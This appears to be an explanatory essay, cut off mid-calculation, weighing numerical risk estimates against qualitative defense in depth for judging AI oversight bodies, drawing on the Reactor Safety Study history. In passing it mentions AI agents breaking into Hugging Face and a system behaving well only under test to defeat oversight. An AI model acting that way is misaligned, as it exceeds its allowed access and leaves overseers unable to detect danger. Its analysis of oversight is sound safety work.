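# Numerical risk estimates or qualitative defense in depth for judging AI oversight institutions

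## The two approaches and a worked example

The developer's safety staff, outside evaluators, government institutes and regulators may examine a powerful AI system before it can do serious harm. Each is an oversight body, meaning an organization, or a unit inside one, whose job is to detect or stop a dangerous AI system or decision. A government that relies on these bodies has to judge whether their combined oversight of a developer is good enough. That judgment affects whether it lets the developer go ahead, pays for another evaluator or gives a regulator more power.

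There are two broad ways to make that judgment. One is to estimate how often each body fails and calculate how often all of them would fail together. The other is to assess, without probabilities, whether the bodies are numerous, independent and different enough that if one misses a danger, another will probably catch it. Engineers and regulators have argued over the same choice for nuclear reactors since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and most of the evidence comes from that dispute.

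The choice now matters in practice for AI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. The two approaches differ in how they judge the protection this added layer of oversight provides.

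### The numerical approach

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into chains of smaller failures, gives each failure a probability and combines these into an overall estimate. Its practitioners ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The idea is older than the 1975 study. Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016) that in 1953 the statistics director of General Electric's operation at Hanford, a US plutonium site, proposed to examine each event leading to a disaster separately and then combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities this way, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure.

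Two kinds of diagram later made the method workable, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes both. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backward through AND and OR gates to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of power, and works forward, branching at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Analysts put a probability on every branch and multiply the probabilities along each path.

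For AI oversight, the initiating event would be a dangerous system reaching the oversight bodies. The tree branches at each body into "caught" and "missed", and the path on which every body misses ends in harm. Each branch point needs a miss probability, which is the chance that the body fails to detect or stop a given danger it was meant to catch. If the bodies fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the next one misses, the probability that all of them miss is the product of their miss probabilities.

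*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is the product of the individual chances, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%, the same as with a single technique.

Most real cases lie in between. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail for one shared reason, so their failures are not independent. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors on the same equipment. Each can break at random, but neither detects high pressure if solids plug the tap that feeds both or a technician miscalibrates both. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed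 with it. Coupling factors are similarities such as the same design, software, procedures, staff or location.

The simplest and most widely used way to include common causes in the calculation is the beta factor (β). It is the assumed share of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layers.

### Three oversight bodies

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute each examine every dangerous case and each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the share of dangerous cases that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

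Now let a fraction β of each body's misses come from a shared cause. With q for the miss probability of one body, the shared part is βq and the part peculiar to each body is (1−β)q. All three miss when the shared cause strikes, or when each happens to miss for reasons of its own:

joint miss = βq + ((1−β)q)³

| β | Shared cause | Separate causes | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% | 0.1% |
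| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.097% | about 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.073% | about 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.013% | about 5% |

A shared cause behind only one miss in a hundred roughly doubles the joint miss probability, and at β = 0.5 the three bodies together miss about half as often as any one of them alone. Adding bodies also helps much less when they share a cause of failure. Under independence, a fourth body with the same 10% miss probability cuts the joint figure from 0.1% to 0.01%. At β = 0.1, if the shared cause disables the fourth body as well, the figure falls only from 1.07% to 1.01%.

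Once β passes a few percent, the formula is close to βq, so the same percentage error in β or q changes the answer about equally. But β is harder to estimate, so most of the uncertainty in the answer comes from β. A government could estimate q by planting known dangerous cases and counting how many each body misses, at least so far as planted cases resemble real ones. To estimate β, it would need cases that all three bodies miss, and a hundred planted cases would yield about one of those at β = 0.1.

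Even for industrial equipment, common-cause events are so rare that analysts struggle to get statistically significant results, as Rausand notes. They set β using expert judgment, a checklist or, where possible, observed data. One checklist, in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the type of equipment. Across that range, the probability of a joint miss in the example varies sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.1%. Institutions may fall outside the range, which was meant for sensors and valves.

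The formula also assumes that a cause disables either one body or all of them, so it can't represent a cause that disables only some. For example, showing outsiders only the finished model could keep the evaluator and the institute from seeing problems while leaving the developer's own staff unaffected. Errors can also make the risk look too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that uncertainties in its own common-cause modeling can sometimes lead to overstating the potential for such failures, which can affect decisions.

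The bodies' errors can be dependent even if the bodies have no ties to each other. Suppose that 90% of dangerous cases are easy, and each body misses 1% of those, while 10% are hard, and each body misses 91%. Each body's average miss probability is still 10%, and within each group the bodies err independently. Yet all three bodies miss the same case about 7.5% of the time, and nearly all of those cases are hard ones. The common cause is the difficulty of the cases, which a review that looked only for shared money or staff would not find.

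### The qualitative approach

The alternative draws on defense in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* explains that knowledge of possible accidents is imperfect, so a plant needs protection robust enough to make up for what its designers failed to foresee. Drouin uses pumps to illustrate the principles. Redundancy means having several pumps instead of one. Independence means that the pumps have separate piping and compartments. Diversity means that some pumps run on electric motors and others on steam. More generally, diversity means using layers that differ in design, method, people or information, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all.

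A reviewer who applied this to the same three bodies would first ask who pays them. The developer employs its own safety team, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet release dates. Its survey of practice up to December 2025 found that outside evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. It cites the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Anthropic now says that an evaluator needs, among other things, to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The government institute is funded differently but is not free of pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US institute, the Center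 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence.

The bodies' access matters as much. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while some government institutes had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. Timing also limits outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) illustrates this with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The danger arose well before the model was finished, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo is an evaluator moving toward the embedded role it recommends, so it has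 a stake in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless. An embedded evaluator that works from the developer's own logs and tools sees more, but it also takes on any faults in them, which adds a new coupling factor.

The reviewer would then look for shared methods and staff. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of evaluation science and the field's independence. If all three bodies rely on the same immature tests, an unsafe model that gets past one will tend to get past the others, whoever pays for the testing. The layers can also share weaknesses through their staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Such ties would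 weaken the layers if they led several bodies to overlook the same dangers, but the criticism alone isn't evidence that they do.

Finally, a body that sees a danger but has no power to act on it is in practice no better than one that missed it. In the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues surveyed, developers took part voluntarily and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information. A government institute without authority to delay a release would be in much the same position as those assessors.

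The result is a verdict or a list of weaknesses, with no probability attached. The reviewer might conclude that oversight is adequate if the institute gets its own access to unfinished models, or that three bodies provide little more protection than one because they all run the same tests. Dung and Mai apply this approach to technical safeguards. They take seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which techniques might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and ask which conditions threaten which techniques. Without assigning probabilities, they tentatively find that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation.

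Although their supporters disagree, the two approaches rely on similar questions. The IEC 61508 checklist that Rausand describes has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of technology and maintenance staff, training and safety culture. A reviewer of oversight bodies would ask much the same things. The engineer converts the answers into points, and the points into β, whereas the reviewer stops at the answers. β matters more to the numerical result than any other input, yet it rests largely on qualitative judgment. The scoring table is also designed for industrial equipment and has no points for political pressure or a shared funder.

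Nuclear regulators use both approaches. Bartel explains that the NRC combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment, which it calls risk-informed regulation. The NRC considers the calculated risk but does not decide on that basis alone. This leaves open whether to require layers of defense regardless of the calculated risk (the structuralist view) or to add them to cover uncertainties in the calculation (the rationalist view).

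### What the evidence has to test

One of two common objections to numerical estimates is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly, or with narrower error bounds, than the evidence supports. Saying that three oversight bodies miss 1.07% of dangers would be false precision if β could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5. NASA had a version of this problem in the 1960s. Bartel writes that the numbers from its fault trees were so uncertain that the agency began to back away from the technique.

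Political misuse, a different fault, occurs when someone selects an estimate, or quotes it without its conditions, to win support for a decision that the evidence does not justify. In the example, a developer that prefers light oversight can choose β = 0.01 and report 0.2%, while an opponent can choose β = 0.5 and report 5%, and both will have used the formula correctly. A minister can also misuse an honest, carefully bounded estimate by quoting the central figure without the bounds.

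Both objections are strongest against absolute estimates of how likely a failure is. A relative estimate only compares two options or weaknesses, and it can be reliable even when too little is known for an absolute one. For example, a government might be choosing between adding a fourth oversight body and making a reform that would halve β for the existing three. If q is 10%, the reform is better when β is above roughly 2%, and the fourth body is better when β is below that. The government therefore needs to know whether β is above 2%, but not whether it is 5% or 50%.

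The case for basing policy on numbers thus contains several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is that the estimates are accurate, meaning that failures occur about as often as predicted. Another is that people make better decisions when they have the numbers. Even poor estimates could improve decisions if building the tree exposes a weakness nobody had noticed, while good estimates could fail to do so if officials ignore them. A further claim is that numbers are harder to misuse, because people can challenge a stated β in a way they can't challenge a general assurance.

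On each of these points, the claim that qualitative judgment does better needs its own evidence, because proving that the numbers are bad would not show that a qualitative verdict is any better. A reviewer who calls three bodies "sufficiently independent" can be mistaken, leave a government unsure what to do next, or adjust the wording to please whoever commissioned the review.

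## The Reactor Safety Study and the political use of its numbers

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) started it in 1972. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published it that October. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

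Officials misused the estimates in three ways. They claimed that the figure established more than it did, they quoted it without its uncertainty, and they had suppressed an earlier, less welcome estimate. Each kind of misuse needs its own remedy. For instance, a rule that every number must carry its error range doesn't help if officials never publish the number.

### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a number

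The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It judged reactor safety qualitatively. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand a list of accidents that experts considered credible, and the AEC relied on defense in depth for the rest. It therefore had no good answer when people asked how likely the worst accident was.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the difficulty to WASH-740, a 1957 report. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked for it while preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much companies have to pay after a nuclear accident. The report's worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.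 Bartel writes that some experts refused to give a number because it would lend credence to the idea that the chance could be estimated. Opponents of nuclear power could therefore quote a death toll, and the AEC had no solid probability to set against it.

In 1964 the committee asked for an update. Reactors had become larger, and the estimated worst case was now higher, at perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the missing probability. The contractor estimated from limited operating data that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, or up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. It had a sound technical reason to distrust the probabilities, but it also withheld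 the consequence estimates, partly, according to Bartel, because of their likely effect on public relations.

Wellock writes that the AEC, having failed to quantify the risk, made a virtue of its qualitative approach. Qualitative language was just as easy to oversell. The AEC left the most severe accidents out of its environmental reviews, saying they were not credible. An industry association argued that research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Such phrases imply a very low probability, but outsiders have no calculation to check.

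Some companies offered calculations, but these could be unreliable. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

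By the early 1970s the AEC was under pressure from several sources. Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents. According to a statement that NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) later sent to Congress, the AEC told the Joint Committee in August 1972 that the study would also support recommendations on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act.

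The AEC's leaders expected a reassuring answer. Wellock cites a staff member's notebook from the time, which records that the general manager thought the new report would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which later became the executive summary. He also joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single life lost. He agreed to the full study in May 1973, after its director roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million. The director had done little of the analysis by then. The AEC finally released the update under threat of a lawsuit, and it was making headlines that September when the director told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

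### How Rasmussen's team built the estimate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission ran it from day to day. No US commercial reactor of the type studied had suffered a fuel melt in some 200 reactor-years of operation, so the team had to calculate the probability of one instead of counting accidents.

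The Reactor Safety Study's event trees started from failures such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power and contained thousands of possible accident paths. For the safety systems on those paths, the team built fault trees from failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and error rates for operators and maintenance crews. This let the team estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if no such system had ever failed. By combining the paths, the team estimated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

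The team used a separate model to estimate the consequences of a release of radioactivity. It worked through 140,000 combinations of the amount released, the weather and the number of people exposed, using census data and weather records from reactor sites. The team had studied only two plants in detail, but it applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000, almost 60 times the one in a million that AEC officials had assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the sudden large pipe break that had dominated safety planning. So although the AEC sponsored the study and had a strong interest in the answer, it did not fully control it. Building the trees had forced the team to examine ordinary failures that designers had neglected because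 they relied on the list of credible accidents.

### What the public heard

The executive summary contained four quite different measures of the same risk:

| Event | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt at a given reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| Core melt at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors that kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a given person living near a reactor | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

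All four follow from one set of calculations, and a speaker could choose among them to suit the audience. According to the summary, the third was the same as the chance of a meteor striking a US population center and killing 1,000 people. Jim Lehrer left out the deaths when he presented *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He gave the study's main finding as a "serious nuclear accident" being about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. By the study's own figures, a core melt somewhere in the country was 5,000 times as likely as the meteor strike.

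The comparisons with other dangers also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained this, but the graphs were labeled only "fatalities". The omission was large. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten prompt deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades.

The NRC's press release went further than the summary and oversold the study. The summary described non-nuclear events as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, but the release, as Hendrie quotes it, described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents". It repeated the figure of one in five billion and quoted the NRC's chairman at the time, who called the report "a soundly based and impressive work" and the estimate objective and meaningful. The summary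 had already left out some of the uncertainty. Notes under its graphs allowed for an error of a factor of five either way in the probabilities, but its table of individual risks gave one in five billion without a range, next to rates for car crashes and drownings that came from national statistics.

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, said on the same television program that people had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson Act. He objected that they had presented it as near-absolute assurance that nuclear power was safe. His account does not show whether the study changed any votes.

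### What the Lewis group found

Udall's complaint led the NRC to appoint seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it and others had not been involved. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the study team had greatly understated the error bounds, but could not say by how much.

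The reviewers could not tell whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low, because it had errors in both directions and they had no way to weigh them against each other. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values, as regulators do, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Both choices made the risk look too high. Gaps in the list of accidents and the treatment of common-cause failures probably made it look too low.

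The reviewers' objection to the common-cause work is clearest in the case of a reactor that fails to shut down. The team's upper and lower estimates of the chance that a common cause would disable the shutdown system differed by a factor of a million. The team used the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is a thousand times below the upper estimate. The reviewers called this "most deplorable" because the lower estimate had no bearing on the problem. An analyst of the three oversight bodies would make the same mistake by taking 0.1 and one in ten million as the limits for β and settling on 0.0001. The joint miss probability would then be 0.1%, about what it would be if the bodies were independent, whereas the upper limit gives 1.1%.

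The study's analysis of a real accident exposed another weakness. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours. In an appendix, the study team treated that time as random, which gave a 63% chance of the valves failing sooner. But the valves had failed because their shared air tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next. Estimating an oversight body's probability of missing a problem invites the same error. An evaluator that never sees a developer's internal logs will miss every problem that appears only there, and averaging those misses into a failure rate would make a fixed cause look random.

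The reviewers thought that the main protection against common-cause failures had to come from dealing with the events that trigger them, such as fires, earthquakes and human error. They argued that if a plant had adequate defenses against those events, much of the dispute about how to calculate common-cause failure would become irrelevant. This view is close to the qualitative approach. For oversight bodies, it would mean removing a shared funder or a shared set of tests without waiting for a value of β.

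They also agreed with the team's decision to leave out sabotage, since nobody could estimate its probability with confidence. This omission matters more for AI oversight than for reactors, because a developer that hides a danger, or a system that behaves well only under test, deliberately defeats oversight.

The evidence offered for the method's accuracy was also weaker than it appeared. The final report included a chart in which observed failure rates for 50 items fell within a factor of four of the rates predicted with fault trees. Lewis and colleagues noted that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate decided the result. Accurate predictions for such devices are weak evidence that the method works for a whole reactor, and even weaker evidence that it would work for an institution.

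Peer review had not corrected these faults. Outside experts had little time between the draft and the final version, and many could not trace a calculation through a report almost a foot thick with no index. Staff ignored or evaded some good criticisms, including repeated requests to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as "early fatalities". One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found that 34 remained in the final report. The group concluded that the summary described the report poorly, did not sufficiently stress the uncertainties and had "lent itself to misuse".

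Yet the group praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, and faster. It considered fault trees and event trees sound because they simply put logic into practice. The study had shown which kinds of accident mattered most. It had found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had fixed the problem as a result. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, did not fully endorse the method. He doubted that it could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

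### The rules of January 1979

The NRC accepted the findings on January 18, 1979. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, and it undertook to correct past statements to Congress and the public. At the same time it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. The instructions to staff that Hendrie enclosed set out what they could do with the study's results until more detailed procedures were ready:

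| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparing nuclear power with other risks | Only with an indication of the wide uncertainty |
| Ranking accident paths or weaknesses | Allowed if the cases are similar enough that poor data do not spoil the comparison |
| Stating how often a subsystem fails | Only with adequate data, and with either quantified uncertainties or a cautious analysis |
| Comparing designs or requirements | Allowed if staff explicitly consider the Lewis group's criticisms |
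| Making a regulatory decision | Never as the principal basis |
| Licensing a particular site with the study's model of accident consequences | Not until the NRC has significantly refined and tested the model, except for relative comparisons |

Staff could send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement. They also had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study.

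The NRC thus kept relative estimates and restricted absolute ones. By contrast, Bartel notes, NASA had backed away from fault trees at about the time the nuclear industry took them up, which gave opponents of nuclear power an argument against the study's statistics. An agency that drops the method avoids the risk of false precision but also loses the ranking of weaknesses.

Under the same rules, a government could use the three-body calculation to decide whether to add a fourth body or reform the existing ones, but it could not cite a joint miss probability of 1.07% as its main reason for letting a developer proceed.

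Most of these rules guard against overselling estimates and leaving out their uncertainty. None requires the NRC to publish an estimate it dislikes. The AEC released the suppressed 1965 update because people outside the agency, first a senator and then a lawyer for antinuclear groups, knew it existed and pressed for it.

### The critics and the industry

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had challenged the AEC over emergency cooling systems, published a long critique of the study in 1977. Its most serious charge concerned quality assurance, the checks that a plant is built as designed. A member of Rasmussen's team had written memos that set out two ways to handle the subject, either collecting only evidence that the checks worked or examining the deficiencies that inspectors had found. The final report left out a long section on quality assurance, and the group's director accused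 the team of deliberate dishonesty.

Lewis and colleagues rejected the accusation. The memos' author had recommended the honest approach, and the team said it had omitted the section because it was not relevant to the task. But the reviewers strongly disapproved of anyone having considered the first approach, and von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of their report. The memos' author also told the reviewers that leaving the material out was right, because opponents could have misused the facts in damaging ways. So even if nobody was dishonest, at least one member of the team thought fear of political misuse was a good reason to withhold evidence. Overselling and suppression can reinforce each other, since people who expect opponents to exploit a bad result have a reason to hide it.

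Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union, made a broader case against the study on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He considered its central findings "technically bankrupt", though he did not call it dishonest. He said the AEC had badly needed a report that reactors were safe, and that such things sometimes come out as wanted, "consciously or unconsciously". The low death tolls in the summary fit this explanation well, but the higher-than-expected core-melt figure is partly evidence against it. Kendall thought the uncertainties were too large for anyone to rule out that reactors were unsafe. He thought the calculation was beyond the engineering science of the day, but that there were other ways to assure safety.

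The industry's representative on the program, John Taylor of Westinghouse, also played down the numbers. He said that reactors were safe because of detailed standards, inspections and backup systems four or five levels deep. Kendall replied that all the backup systems had failed in the Browns Ferry fire. Taylor answered that many had, but that nobody had died, which he took as a sign that defense in depth worked. Playing down the numbers did not settle the argument, because without probabilities the two men had no agreed way to decide whether the fire showed that the layers were strong or that they shared a weakness.

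The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gave the industry's technical reply. It agreed with the Lewis group on most points but not on the direction of the error. EPRI argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. Applied to a core-melt chance of one in 20,000, those factors would give a most likely value of about one in 240,000 and a worst case of one in 5,000. EPRI also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's own analysts confirmed the charge of false precision. In a later progress report, EPRI remarked that the Lewis group had found little that EPRI's own 1975 reviews had not.

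Kendall and the industry therefore both thought the study had overstated its precision, but they disagreed about whether its errors meant reactors could be much more dangerous than estimated. Later counts of real accidents bear on that question.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading control panel, the operators thought the valve was closed, and they later shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

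Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as major sources of risk, so the accident supported the study's ranking of weaknesses. But they had not foreseen this exact sequence of events, and the reactor had a different design from the two the team had studied. Bartel points out that the study included no path in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread an instrument. The accident could do little to confirm the figure of one in 20,000, since a single event is compatible with a wide range of rates.

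The NRC had received that ranking in 1975 and made too little use of it. Half a year before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that small leaks and human error received too little weight in the agency's research and regulatory priorities. They also complained that the executive summary had drawn attention away from more serious questions of reactor safety. Overselling the absolute number misled the public, and it also provoked a quarrel that distracted from the study's most useful result.

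According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's withdrawal had discouraged its staff from using risk assessment. After the accident, expert commissions called for more of it, and the NRC expanded its research on human error, fires and earthquakes. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important for licensing reviews, new designs and deciding what to research and inspect. According to the history, the method recovered partly because analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

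## Whether very small failure probabilities can be known

The Lewis group could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study had overestimated or underestimated the chance of an accident. Some of the reasons were specific to that study, but others apply to any claim that a failure is very rare, because the rarer a failure is, the more experience it takes to check the claim.

### What a clean record can establish

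Suppose an outside evaluator has examined 30 planted dangerous AI systems and caught all of them. Its observed miss rate is zero, but it could still miss the next one. If its true miss probability is q and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all n cases is (1−q)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1−q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1−q) is close to −q, so:

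q ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator misses nothing in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss probability is about 3/n. If the probability were any higher, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. After 30 clean cases, the upper bound is therefore about 10%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had begun to report operations with no deaths or complications.

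The same rule applies to several bodies together. The three oversight bodies in the earlier example would jointly miss 0.1% of dangers if their failures were independent. To confirm that figure from results alone, a government would need about 3,000 dangerous cases that all three bodies examined and at least one caught, which would take 58 years at one case a week. A single joint miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cases.

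Testing each body separately on 30 cases and multiplying the three upper bounds of 10% also gives 0.1%, apparently with thousands fewer cases, but only by assuming that the bodies fail independently. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. If the bodies are independent, all three are unlikely to be as bad as their bounds allow, so 0.1% is probably too high. But if they share a cause of failure, the joint miss probability could be close to 10%, and separate tests would not reveal it.

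### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

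One possible shortcut to estimating a very small failure probability is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program and projected that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

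Another shortcut, similar to using several oversight bodies, is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and have the system use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case in which the true rate of these joint failures is one in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would understate the risk more than 300-fold.

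Independence has also failed in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to programmers making similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being harder than others, as with the easy and hard cases in the three-body example. Such experiments can detect dependence only when joint failures are common enough to observe, so they can't show that failures are independent at lower rates.

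Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone who starts with no other information, the chance of running another t hours without a failure after t failure-free hours is only 50%. A 1,000-hour test therefore can't justify a 50% chance of a million hours without failure unless the tester already had strong grounds to expect that. A good track record with similar products also gives only limited assurance. After n successes in n attempts, again starting from no other information, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). By that formula, an evaluator that had made ten assessments, all of them sound, would still have about an 8% chance of getting the next one wrong.

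These results limit how small a probability anyone can demonstrate, but modest claims can still be tested. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their conclusion but objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, for example, but then it matters more whether the test setup is sound and can tell right answers from wrong ones.

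Regulators have responded in different ways. Britain's nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms, so the numerical rule led to defense in depth. Airliner certification guidelines were more qualitative and called for good development practice, because nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate for software.

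In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call that kind of approach reasonable in principle but point out that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability. When experts disagree about which practices are sufficient, they are disagreeing about how often certified systems will fail, which is a question about probability. The lack of evidence therefore remains even if no number is given. A reviewer who declares that three oversight bodies make a disaster practically impossible would need the same 3,000 joint cases, or more, to support the verdict with results.

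### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Analysts who can't observe a rare failure can still calculate its probability from the probabilities of its parts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

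Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, which is the only part that the calculation supplies. Suppose it is one in a million, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 100 if it were:

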